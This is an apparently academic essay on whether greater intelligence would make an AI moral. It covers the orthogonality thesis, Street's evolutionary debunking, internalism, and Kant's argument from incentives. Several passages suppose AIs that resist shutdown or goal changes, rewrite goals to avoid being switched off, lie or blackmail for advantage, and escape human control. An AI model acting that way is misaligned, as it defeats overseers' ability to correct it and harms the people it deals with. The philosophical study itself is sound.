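He then argues that coherence leads outward, from the agent to everyone else:

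- A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future self. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined a woman called Hortense who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. But she knows that when the day comes she will care and will cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital.
- Software can be copied and divided. An artificial agent will therefore see no sharp line between a future self that carries out its plans and a separate descendant that does so.
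- The same holds looking backward. The agent's designers aimed it at something, so it should treat what they wanted as evidence about its own goal. It would then see that people want paperclips for holding paper, and would make useful ones.
- Its designers were also shaped by other people's aims, so there is no sharp line between their goals and everyone else's. An agent that tries to make its goals cohere with those of all creatures is, Petersen suggests, already reasoning ethically.

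The backward step is the least convincing. A woman who learns that her parents raised her to run the family plantation can fully understand what they wanted without wanting it herself. Two things can also be different without a sharp line between them, as a hill and a mountain are. And an agent whose goals conflict with other people's can remove the conflict by giving theirs no weight.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, because his conclusion depends on several claims all being true. He admits that an agent with a simple goal, such as making copies of one precisely specified object, might have nothing to learn, and that we would then be "in serious trouble". His later paper *Machines learning values* (2020) still lists as unsolved the problem of how any system could learn its final values.

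### Street's Darwinian dilemma

All the supporting arguments so far assume that reasoning can start from roughly the right place. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives a reason to doubt that human reasoning does, if moral realism is true. Her premise is that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Almost everywhere, people think that they should protect their own lives, do more for their children than for strangers, return favours and punish those who harm them. Creatures with the opposite attitudes would have left few descendants. Street thinks that genes gave our ancestors basic inclinations rather than particular moral beliefs, and that these inclinations shaped the judgements people later made. She compares them to a chimpanzee's inclination to help those who have helped it. She grants that the evolutionary story is partly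 speculative.

Street asks realists how this influence relates to the moral truths they believe in. They might say there is no relation. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide where the boat goes. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck, and our moral beliefs could likewise be true only by an extraordinary coincidence.

A realist may reply that people can correct for evolution's influence by reflecting on their inclinations and rejecting some of them. Street agrees that reflection has changed moral beliefs a great deal. But people can test a moral belief only against their other moral beliefs, together with the facts. If natural selection distorted all their moral beliefs, they are using distorted beliefs to correct distorted beliefs. More intelligence would not help, because it would only let them do the same thing faster and more thoroughly.

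Realists might say instead that natural selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. She proposes that moral judgements spread because they linked circumstances to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. People who thought they should care for their children did care for them, and the children survived. This explanation works whether or not the judgement is true. Street considers it better than the tracking account because it is simpler and clearer, and because it better explains why people hold these particular beliefs.

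Street concludes that we should give up realism and accept that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things, not that all our moral beliefs are false. If she is right, the first premise of the rationalist argument fails. If realism is true but her other points hold, the second premise fails, at least for human beings.

Some philosophers dispute the science. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account are flawed, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether Street has a satisfactory evolutionary explanation of moral belief. A common philosophical reply, set out in *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), is that her argument would also undermine our judgements about what we have reason to believe, including that we have reason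 to believe in evolution.

### The principle of universal benevolence

The most important reply for a rationalist comes from de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. They accept that evolution explains many moral beliefs, such as the belief that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that this weakens the case for those beliefs. But they argue that evolution can't explain the principle of universal benevolence, which Henry Sidgwick defended in the nineteenth century and which holds that one individual's good matters no more than any other's "from the point of view of the universe". Natural selection would hardly favour people who cared as much about strangers as about their own children.

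De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that belief in the principle came from reason. The ability to reason generally helps people survive, but they can also use it on questions unrelated to survival, as they do in advanced mathematics. They expect rational beings to converge on the principle, and they find versions of it in Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu thought.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, replies that the principle is of no use by itself, because it requires us to count everyone's good equally without specifying what is good for anyone. De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree that it is empty without a theory of well-being. The obvious addition is that pain is bad, but few beliefs have a more plausible evolutionary explanation, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have been less likely to survive. If an evolutionary explanation undermines the belief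 that we should favour our children, it should also undermine the belief that pain is bad. If we can defend the belief about pain in some other way, people may be able to defend favouring their children in the same way.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that if every theory of well-being has an evolutionary explanation, none is at a disadvantage and the debate between them is unchanged. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great, then discover that they were all brainwashed. They shouldn't go back to that argument.

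In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp (2025) also questions whether universal benevolence is the only principle to survive. He points out that natural selection favours people who care about themselves and their relatives, not pure egoists. Egoism, the view that each person has reason to promote only her own good, is therefore no easier to explain away than universal benevolence. He adds that the religious traditions mostly connect kindness with roles and relationships, and that many of them also approve of some self-love. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, goes further and proposes how people could have come to believe in universal benevolence even if it were not true.

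### Agents with other origins

Charles Darwin suggested that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, mothers would think it right to kill their fertile daughters. Street adds that if we had evolved more like lions, men might feel they ought to kill other men's infants, and the mothers might not hold it against them. She also suggests that if we had evolved more like ants, we might care about our own survival only as far as it helped the community. These creatures could all be highly intelligent and reason without mistakes, but they would start from different values.

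An agent that natural selection did not produce would be free of these particular influences. But its first values would have another source, such as its builders' aims or an accident in how they built it, and we could again ask whether that source had any connection with moral truth.

Rationalists can answer that if moral truths are like mathematical ones, a mind's starting point shouldn't matter. Intelligent aliens would surely agree that 7 + 5 = 12, however they evolved. But agents have ways of finding arithmetic mistakes that they may lack for moral ones. An agent that miscalculates its fuel may run out before it arrives, whereas a tyrant with false moral beliefs can get everything he wants without any result showing him that he is wrong. His beliefs may not contradict each other either, because a set of false moral beliefs can be as consistent as a set of true ones.

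Crisp tries to find out what any rational being would accept by imagining visits to two planets. On one, the inhabitants sacrifice something valuable for no reason. On the other, they give no special weight to their own good. He finds the beings on the first planet harder to regard as rational, and takes this to favour universal benevolence over egoism. But he notes that philosophers of comparable ability have always disagreed about ethics, and he thinks they should suspend judgement about which of them is right. A much more intelligent agent might settle the disagreement, or it might understand every position better than its defenders do and still find no grounds for choosing between them.

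If such an agent did find the moral truth, we might not like it. One reader of the forum post observed that if our moral beliefs are badly wrong, the correct ones could look almost arbitrary to us. Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that a morally adequate superintelligence might even cause human extinction, if that were morally good.

### Moral judgement and motive

Hume separated knowing virtue from conforming the will to it. Moral internalists hold that anyone who knows what is right has at least some motivation to do it, and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has shown how their view could complete the rationalist argument. If there are objective moral truths, and agents can know them, a superintelligence will know them. If internalism is also true, the superintelligence will be motivated to act on them.

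Dung distinguishes two kinds of internalism. According to strong internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it, or has a reason to. According to conditional internalism, this holds only if she meets some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. Many internalists prefer the conditional version because a severely depressed person may know that she ought to call her sister and feel no inclination to do it. Many also think that other motives can outweigh the moral one. If either view is right, moral judgment doesn't guarantee moral action, since a superintelligence might not be psychologically normal in the relevant sense, or might have stronger motives. Dung therefore tests the argument with strong internalism, the version most favorable to it.

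The standard objection to internalism is the amoralist, someone who understands morality very well, gives excellent ethical advice and perhaps teaches moral philosophy, but has no inclination to do what she says people ought to do. Some psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists usually accept that such people could exist but deny that they make genuine moral judgements. On one view, when the amoralist says that lying is wrong, she means that other people call it "wrong". On another, she has not fully mastered the concept of wrongness.

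Dung argues that strong internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what intelligent agents will do. He imagines a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalists can accept that this could happen, but they have to say that the superintelligence did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong. Dung remarks that this is "not comforting". Similarly, it is a necessary truth that bachelors are unmarried, but a bachelor can still get married, after which he no longer counts as a bachelor.

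A rationalist who argues that a superintelligence would make genuine moral judgements because it knows every truth, moral truths included, still has to show how growing intelligence would give a motive to an agent that lacks one. If strong internalism is true, making a moral judgement involves motivation as well as understanding. Claiming that enough intelligence produces moral judgements then assumes that it produces moral motives, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. If internalism is false, intelligence may be enough for moral judgement, but the judgement may not motivate the agent. Peter Railton has suggested that agents may learn to respond to moral considerations and to other features of the world together, but that is a claim about how minds develop, and it does not follow from internalism.

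The premises are fairly popular among specialists. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, answered as follows:

| View | Accept or lean towards it |
|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% |
| Moral anti-realism | 25.88% |
| Other answers on realism | 11.40% |
| Moral internalism | 41.18% |
| Moral externalism, the denial of internalism | 44.80% |
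| Other answers on internalism | 16.74% |

The answers to each question add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because some people gave more than one. The figures do not show how many metaethicists are both realists and internalists, which is what the argument requires. If the same people answered both questions, the share could be anywhere from about 7 to 41 per cent. It would be about 27 per cent if the two views were unrelated, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower. The survey had no question about moral scepticism, and it did not separate strong from conditional internalism.

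### What a guarantee needs

The rationalist argument guarantees moral improvement only if five conditions hold. Moral truths must exist, and enough intelligence must lead any agent to them, whatever values it starts with. The agent must then accept those truths as its own judgements, the judgements must motivate it, and that motive must outweigh all its other motives. If any of these conditions fails for some kind of agent, an agent of that kind could behave badly however intelligent it became.

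The guarantee requires all five conditions to be true, so it may be implausible even if each condition is plausible. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 59 per cent. The remainder is the chance that this argument does not ensure that a superintelligence would be good, though it could still turn out well for other reasons.

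The forum post claims only that each link is a tendency. But these two tendencies don't guarantee that intelligent agents tend to have good goals. Suppose intelligence correlates at 0.5 with true moral beliefs, and true moral beliefs correlate at 0.5 with good goals. The correlation between intelligence and good goals could then be anything from −0.5 to 1. If intelligence affected goals only by improving moral beliefs, and nothing else connected them, the correlation would be 0.25. But intelligence may also help an agent invent excuses or avoid being caught, and these effects could be larger.

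The argument does support the prediction that if an agent already wants to do what is right, and there are moral truths it can discover, greater intelligence should help it find out what is right and how to do it. Bostrom (2003) accepted a version of this in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, writing that so far as ethics is a cognitive pursuit, a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking. But he thought its designers would have to decide its initial goals.

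## The orthogonality thesis and the claim that intelligence needs good values

Designers have to decide what a superintelligence will want only if its intelligence doesn't determine its goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that it doesn't. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent with more or less any final goal could, in principle, have more or less any level of intelligence. He pictures intelligence and final goals as orthogonal axes, meaning axes at right angles, on a graph where nearly every point represents a possible agent. In his examples, a superintelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

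### Scope and exceptions

By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly instrumental intelligence. The words "in principle" limit his claim to what is logically possible. He adds that it may be hard in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including one that respects human beings. The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions:

- A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal.
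- An agent has a goal only if the goal guides its decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence.
- An agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

These exceptions don't favour good goals over bad ones. For example, the goal of making everyone miserable takes up no more memory than the goal of making everyone happy.

Bostrom thinks people underestimate the range of possible goals because all the intelligent beings they know are human. Evolution would probably have given intelligent aliens motives connected with food, injury or offspring, and perhaps loyalty to a group. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

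### Hume's theory of motivation

According to Hume's theory of motivation, a belief can't move anyone to act unless a desire goes with it. The belief that it will rain leads a man to take an umbrella only if he wants to stay dry. Likewise, the belief that theft is wrong stops a burglar only if he wants to avoid doing wrong. The theory therefore rules out an objection that a rationalist might raise, that intelligence brings true moral beliefs and these beliefs bring good motives.

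Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, so Bostrom describes three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true without it:

1. Some beliefs may motivate by themselves, but an agent may also have a standing desire strong enough to override them.
2. An agent may become as intelligent as we like without acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
3. Someone may be able to build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires, and to direct it at any goal.

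A rationalist has to exclude all three. Overriding desires are the hardest to exclude because they are common among people. The gambler who breaks his promise to his wife, for example, has one.

### Intelligence and full rationality

Bostrom makes his claim about intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers think a rational agent must also have sensible preferences. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains on every day except future Tuesdays. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone, but in advance he would rather have agony on a Tuesday than a slight ache on a Wednesday. Street's Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday, is a version of this man.

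Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because his argument requires only that the man could be intelligent. Like Hortense, the man could plan his operation with great skill.

Bostrom applies the same distinction to morality. Even if any fully rational agent would grasp the moral facts and act on them, an agent might lack whatever faculty this requires and still be extremely good at getting what it wants. This argument doesn't show that a fully rational agent could be wicked. But a rationalist who accepts the distinction can't infer that an agent is good from its skill at engineering, persuasion or war, because these skills are evidence only of intelligence.

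### Armstrong's argument

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, published the year after Bostrom's paper, Armstrong defends a narrower thesis because he thinks Bostrom's is false if taken literally. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, with two exceptions. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check.

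He begins with ideal agents that accept any reward signal. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The reward is a separate input, so we can replace it without changing how the agent predicts or chooses.

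Suppose drug A saves 90 per cent of patients and drug B saves 20 per cent. An agent that receives 1 point for each survivor expects 0.9 points per patient from A and 0.2 from B, so it chooses A. An agent that receives 1 point for each death expects 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B, so it chooses B. Both agents use the same medical knowledge, and both score higher if it is accurate.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations. Armstrong therefore imagines an agent with AIXI's impossible resources designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If it could succeed, then such a machine is possible, even if its designer is not. A critic may doubt that it would succeed, so Armstrong spells out what the critic would have to believe. There would have to be some goal, G, such that:

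1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
3. A human society would also fail, even with strong motives, huge resources and a million years to work on it.
4. A rich human society that was determined to achieve G could not do so.
5. No alien society could do so either.
6. No pattern of rewards could train a highly efficient agent to pursue G.
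7. No evolutionary pressures could produce one.

The other claims all follow from the first, and Armstrong lists them to show how strong the first claim is. Someone who believes that intelligence guarantees good values has to accept the whole list for every bad goal, since a single exception would break the guarantee. Claim 4 is especially hard to accept, because if G is the conquest of a neighbouring country, it implies that no society could pursue conquest competently. A defender of the guarantee could reply that human societies are not intelligent enough for their values to improve, but then has to say how much more intelligence they need and why it would improve their values.

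Armstrong next assumes that people can build an AI with human-level intelligence, and asks which goals they could give it. Human beings already have an enormous range of motives. He mentions saints, firefighters, serial killers and the crowds who used to enjoy public executions. He argues that people could build an AI with any goal that a person has ever had, for example by copying that person's brain in software.

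He then extends the range of possible goals further. People will do almost anything at gunpoint, and many will do extreme things for a salary, including organising the logistics of a genocide. Designers could build similar coercion into a single system. An intelligent part would want above all to survive, while a simpler part would measure progress towards some goal and punish the intelligent part when progress was too slow. Designers could also build an agent whose only goal was to frustrate someone else's plans.

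He is less confident about superintelligent systems, because the process that creates them might favour some goals over others. But he thinks it very unlikely that all such systems would converge on a few goals. Builders with immoral goals who suspected this convergence was coming would try to prevent it, and it would happen only if they failed every time.

He also describes an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If someone connected an Oracle to a human-level AI with some goal G, the AI could ask what each possible action would lead to and choose the best one for G. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. A critic who objects that any superintelligence would be moral enough to refuse to answer a murderer's questions has to hold that nobody can build a superintelligent system that only predicts, even though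 every superintelligence has to be able to predict.

Armstrong claims to have made his thesis more likely for the agents people could build, though not to have proved it. He also claims to have shown that high intelligence by itself constrains an agent's final goals very little.

### Why agents protect their goals

Armstrong's thesis is about which agents can exist, and he doesn't try to show how their goals change over time. Someone who believes moral improvement is guaranteed could therefore accept that an agent may start with bad goals, but argue that it will lose them as it becomes more intelligent.

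Bostrom gives a reason to expect the opposite. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing them. A father offered a pill that would make him happier but end his love for his daughter would probably refuse it, because he would judge the offer by what he cares about now, which includes her. Similarly, an agent that wants paperclips would judge a proposed change to that goal by how many paperclips would result. It would still change its subgoals whenever it found a better way to make paperclips.

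This reason applies equally to good and bad goals. Kind and cruel agents will both try to stay as they are, and more intelligence will help them recognise and resist influences that would change them. But the argument assumes that the agent knows what its goals are. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what they are, and Petersen's argument was about an artificial agent in the same position.

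Bostrom also lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals:

- Others can see its goals and will deal with it only if it has certain ones, such as keeping its promises.
- Others have preferences about its goals, which it wants to satisfy or frustrate.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its goal costs more to store than it is likely to be worth.

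Only the agent that wants to become compassionate is aiming at moral improvement, and it has to value compassion before it starts.

### When an agent has reason to change its goals

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe many cases in which an agent would change its goals to influence others. In one, an AI wants only to make paperclips and realises that its programmers are likely to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, because it expects to make more paperclips that way. It then no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips, even when it later becomes powerful enough to do so.

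This works only if the agent expects the change to serve its present goals, the agent cares how others treat it, and those others can see at least part of what it wants. Miller and colleagues therefore distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. In the strong version, more or less any goal can go with more or less any level of intelligence in any environment, while in the weak version each such combination is possible in some environment. Their cases count only against the strong version. They think the thesis applies in full to an agent that is by far the most powerful in its environment, because it doesn't need to worry about what others think of it.

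Even when an agent changes its goals, the change may be for the worse. It could make itself vengeful to deter attackers, or make its threats more credible to blackmail people. It might also have reason not to become honest. In one example, an agent has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if he can't tell which it is, he will only raid the fields. Everyone knows whether the agent can lie. If it can't, the attacker will treat its silence as a sign of weakness, so he will destroy the castle half the time. If it can, he will learn nothing from what it says and will always raid. If the agent loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 20 when the fields are raided, an honest agent loses 50 on average, compared with 20 for a dishonest one.

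Fierce competition could eliminate most of an agent's original values. Miller and colleagues imagine agents that meet in pairs every day to play a game similar to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent can show what share of its values concerns good relations with others, and those with the largest share win the most resources. If agents with slightly fewer resources die, the survivors will end up valuing almost nothing except good relations. Such agents would be reliable partners, but they would have lost any love of art or concern for helpless bystanders, along with any love of paperclips.

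### Possible, buildable and likely

People who argue about the orthogonality thesis often run together three claims about highly intelligent agents with bad goals:

- Such agents are possible.
- People could build one.
- People are likely to build one.

Armstrong's arguments support the claim that such agents are possible and, less strongly, that people could build one. Dung uses reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns to increase a numerical reward, as further evidence about what people could build. Developers can train a system to become very good at earning almost any reward that doesn't come too rarely. A system playing a video game may even learn to go round in circles for ever because that happens to score points. Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could also train a system to handle a broad range of complex real-world tasks. If only some rewards could,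 this would limit the goals that very capable systems could have.

How likely people are to build such an agent depends on their methods, their motives and how well they check the results. Armstrong expects real teams to aim at a small part of the range of possible goals, though they may miss. For designers, he writes, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

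Critics rightly object when defenders of the thesis argue only that such agents are possible, then write as if people were likely to build one. Bostrom claims in his paper that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with human-like values. That is an engineering claim and needs its own evidence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects what he calls the practical version of the thesis, because he thinks anyone who accepts it can't regard education as a means of moral betterment. But most people have some sympathy and want others to approve of them, so education could improve them even if quite different agents are possible.

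However, the possibility of such agents is enough to refute a guarantee, even if every superintelligence ever built turns out to be good. The agents must be possible under the actual laws of nature, because a being that could exist only under other laws would not break a guarantee based on ours. Bostrom's claim about logical possibility is therefore too weak to refute the guarantee, but Armstrong's claim about what could exist in our universe would refute it if true.

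### Müller and Cannon on reflection

Others argue that an agent can't become very intelligent without also improving its values. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence. But they think the kind of AI people fear, one that could escape human control, would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals.

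Müller and Cannon give the example of a chess computer, which ordinarily considers only moves on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the board and work out that it could win more games by seizing the electricity supply or killing its opponents. They argue that an agent able to see this should also be able to see that some things matter more than chess. They then imagine a vastly improved Go-playing program. People who warn about AI expect such a program to have thoughts like "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but seem to think it can't have thoughts like "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon see no good reason why it could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

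Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that being able to consider a thought is different from concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence would lead it to conclude that it is not. It could also consider whether some things are more important than winning at Go, but if it measures importance only by games won, it will conclude that nothing is.

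Someone could give an AI a standard that doesn't depend on its own goal, such as the Ten Commandments or total pleasure minus total suffering. Häggström agrees that the AI could then work out that killing everyone would be wrong by that standard. But it would still need a reason to care about the standard.

Häggström accepts that a superintelligence might sometimes reflect on its final goals, but he expects it to change them only rarely, when the change would serve the goals it already has. For example, a more powerful AI might offer 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips to an AI built to make paperclips if it agrees to care about ecosystems instead, and threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds if the paperclip-maker refuses. The paperclip-maker would agree because that would lead to more paperclips.

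The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever agent couldn't simply see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that an agent that changed its goal for this reason would never really have had paperclips as its final goal. He later admitted that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal.

His argument would fail if the rationalist argument succeeded, a possibility that Häggström calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. Häggström remarks that ours would then be a "beautifully benign world", whose laws allow intelligence to exist and guarantee that enough of it will work for the good. He is sceptical but does not rule it out. Armstrong's comments also suggested to him an intermediate possibility, that superintelligent agents might settle on one of a limited number of goals, some good and some bad,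 depending on where they started.

Müller and Cannon are right that a very intelligent agent could ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. But their evidence is that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that reflection can change an agent's goals, not that it must or that it will improve them. For example, a doctor may reflect on his life, decide that medicine is trivial, and join a violent sect.

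### Railton on learning

Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that the abilities to respond well to evidence and to ethical considerations may share a root. In his account, infants learn about other people much as they learn about objects, by forming expectations and correcting them. To predict people well, they have to represent other people's desires and beliefs as well as their own. By the age of three or four, children question rules from people in authority if they think the rules are unfair or harmful.

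If sensitivity to ethics and general intelligence develop together, it may be impossible to remove the first from an AI system without damaging the second. Railton finds suggestive evidence in psychopaths. Research shows that they have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, even for themselves, despite their popular image as cool and rational.

Some people are manipulative without having these problems. Railton grants that "Machiavellian" personalities can be quite intelligent and succeed for a long time by exploiting others. He answers that it is easier to exploit a community that gathers knowledge than to build one. Self-driving cars, for example, would learn faster if they shared their data than if each used its own to gain an advantage over the others.

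This is a good reason to expect intelligent agents to cooperate with those they learn from, but such agents may still treat everyone else badly. Scientists in a weapons laboratory may share their results freely and give one another full credit while developing a poison gas.

Dung replies that a system can have moral skill without moral motives. A superintelligence could be like the amoralist, who gives excellent ethical advice but has no wish to follow it. If it wanted only paperclips, it would normally have no reason to start wanting what is morally right. Dung adds that Railton does not claim every possible superintelligence would be moral, so even if Railton is right, he has shown only that good values are likely.

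This reply is less effective against Railton than it first appears, because he defines sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity both to detect them and to respond appropriately, which is more than skill at answering questions. His evidence doesn't show that learning to understand the world requires this whole capacity, though if it did, motive might come with skill. An impulsive psychopath may plan badly because he is impulsive, not because he lacks concern for others, and the successful manipulators suggest that a person can learn to understand people without learning to care about them.

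In support of the idea that intelligence and morality go together, Dung mentions Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. Armstrong uses other scientists to argue that they don't. He lists the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and, among those who may have done real evil, Philipp Lenard, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who supported Hitler. Neither set of scientists is a representative sample, and whether they lived in a free or a fascist country may have affected their politics more than their intelligence did.

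### Heylighen on relevance

Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) that intelligence would not work at all without values. Any realistic situation offers far too many possibilities for an agent to examine them all. Chess, for example, allows about 30 moves per turn and lasts about 60 turns, which gives about 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences. In the real world, the number of possibilities has no limit. An agent therefore needs a way to pick out what is relevant before it starts to reason, a difficulty AI researchers call the frame problem.

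Heylighen thinks that values solve the problem of deciding what to pay attention to. Evolution gave animals many separate preferences and aversions, such as a dislike of bitter food, which direct their attention to what matters for survival. A machine with one rigid goal would have no such guide. If it tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to list termites, rust, sunspots, nesting birds and so on, and would never finish the list.

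Heylighen argues that language models solve the problem by absorbing human values along with human knowledge. They learn from billions of texts to predict plausible continuations, and most authors write what their readers will find morally acceptable. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose something like "morally wrong". If someone asks it to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it won't propose using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible suggestion. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

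An agent needs some way to decide what is relevant, but it doesn't need good values for this. A burglar looking at a house notices the window locks, the dog and the neighbour's light, and ignores the colour of the curtains, because he is looking for what matters to the burglary. Chess programs estimate which positions are promising instead of examining every sequence of moves, and they beat all human players even though they value only winning. Heylighen would answer that such shortcuts work only in a narrow field. But his best examples of flexible intelligence are animals, whose values evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for goodness.

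His argument against rigid goals has a similar limit. If he is right, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would be too inflexible to be dangerous. But an agent can have many values and still be bad. A conqueror may want land, glory, obedience and revenge, balance them skilfully as circumstances change, and see at once which of his neighbours is weakest.

Heylighen's claim about language models concerns how developers have made one kind of system, so it does not affect the thesis that other agents are possible. Even for language models, it supports only a tendency to choose the morally better option, and Heylighen says there is no guarantee that they always will. He recognises that a criminal may ask a model for help, and that developers need to train models to refuse. He also allows that a model might think of blackmailing a well-meaning user's boss to save the user's job, though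 he expects training to prevent this. Experiments are needed to find out how well such training works.

A model that learns its values from human texts will also learn any flaws in those values. A model trained only on the letters and account books of eighteenth-century slave traders would learn what was relevant to a trader's questions about a voyage, but it would also learn to count the people on board as cargo.

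## Whether power strengthens or weakens the reasons for moral restraint

Agents with bad values may still behave well towards anyone who can penalise bad behaviour. A slave trader who cared nothing for justice had to pay his sailors and keep his word to his bankers, because they could refuse to deal with him again, but the captives in the hold could seldom penalise him for anything. Some optimists argue from such incentives that clever agents will restrain themselves, whatever their final goals, if they need one another for long enough.

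### Kant's race of devils

Immanuel Kant gave the boldest version of the argument in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). In the chapter *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, he argued that the problem of organising a state can be solved "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent". He was answering the common opinion that only a nation of angels could keep up a republic, because selfish people would ruin it. Each devil wants laws that protect him but secretly hopes to exempt himself from them. A good constitution sets these selfish aims against one another, so that in public the devils act as if they had no such aims. For example, a devil who would like to steal also wants to keep his own property, so he will vote for a police force, and the other devils will make sure that it watches him too.

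Kant thought that similar pressures work between states. Hostile neighbours force a people to form a state for defence. Trade then gives states a reason to prevent wars, which they do "without any moral urge". He was too confident about trade, since Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

Kant did not count any of this as moral improvement. He held that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty, and a devil who obeys because the police are watching is "a good citizen even if not a morally good person". He did expect people to become morally better under a good constitution, though he did not expect good morals to produce it. Anyone who counts better conduct as moral improvement can say the devils have improved, but their better conduct will last only as long as the checks on it do.

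His "guarantee" is also weaker than the word suggests. He admits that nobody can use it to predict the future. It shows only that peace is not a fantasy, which he thinks is enough to give us a duty to work for it.

The devils can check one another because none of them is much stronger than the rest. Kant expected that if one state became strong enough to rule the others as a single world monarchy, it would turn into a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He called the peace that a despot produces by weakening everybody else "the burial ground of freedom", and he preferred many independent states, even with the risk of war between them.

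### When cooperation pays

Defecting is always the better choice for a player in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperating can be better if the players expect to meet again. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the model of selection. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose also that a single defection ends cooperation for good.

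Let *w* be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is lower if she is impatient, or if she may never see her partner again. She can then expect:

- 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which equals 3/(1 − *w*), if she cooperates throughout;
- 5 + *w* + *w*² + …, which equals 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), if she defects now.

Cooperating does at least as well as defecting when *w* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At a weight of 0.6, she expects 7.5 from cooperating and 6.5 from defecting. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the same payoffs in his two computer tournaments around 1980, and a program called Tit for Tat won both. It began by cooperating and then copied its opponent's previous move.

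Repeating the game makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each player expects the other always to defect, neither gains by being the first to cooperate. And if both know which round will be the last, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and so on back to the first.

Intelligence helps a player see all this, but it doesn't determine how much she cares about the future. Even if experiments show that more intelligent people cooperate more in repeated games, a brilliant swindler who is about to leave town has little reason to be honest.

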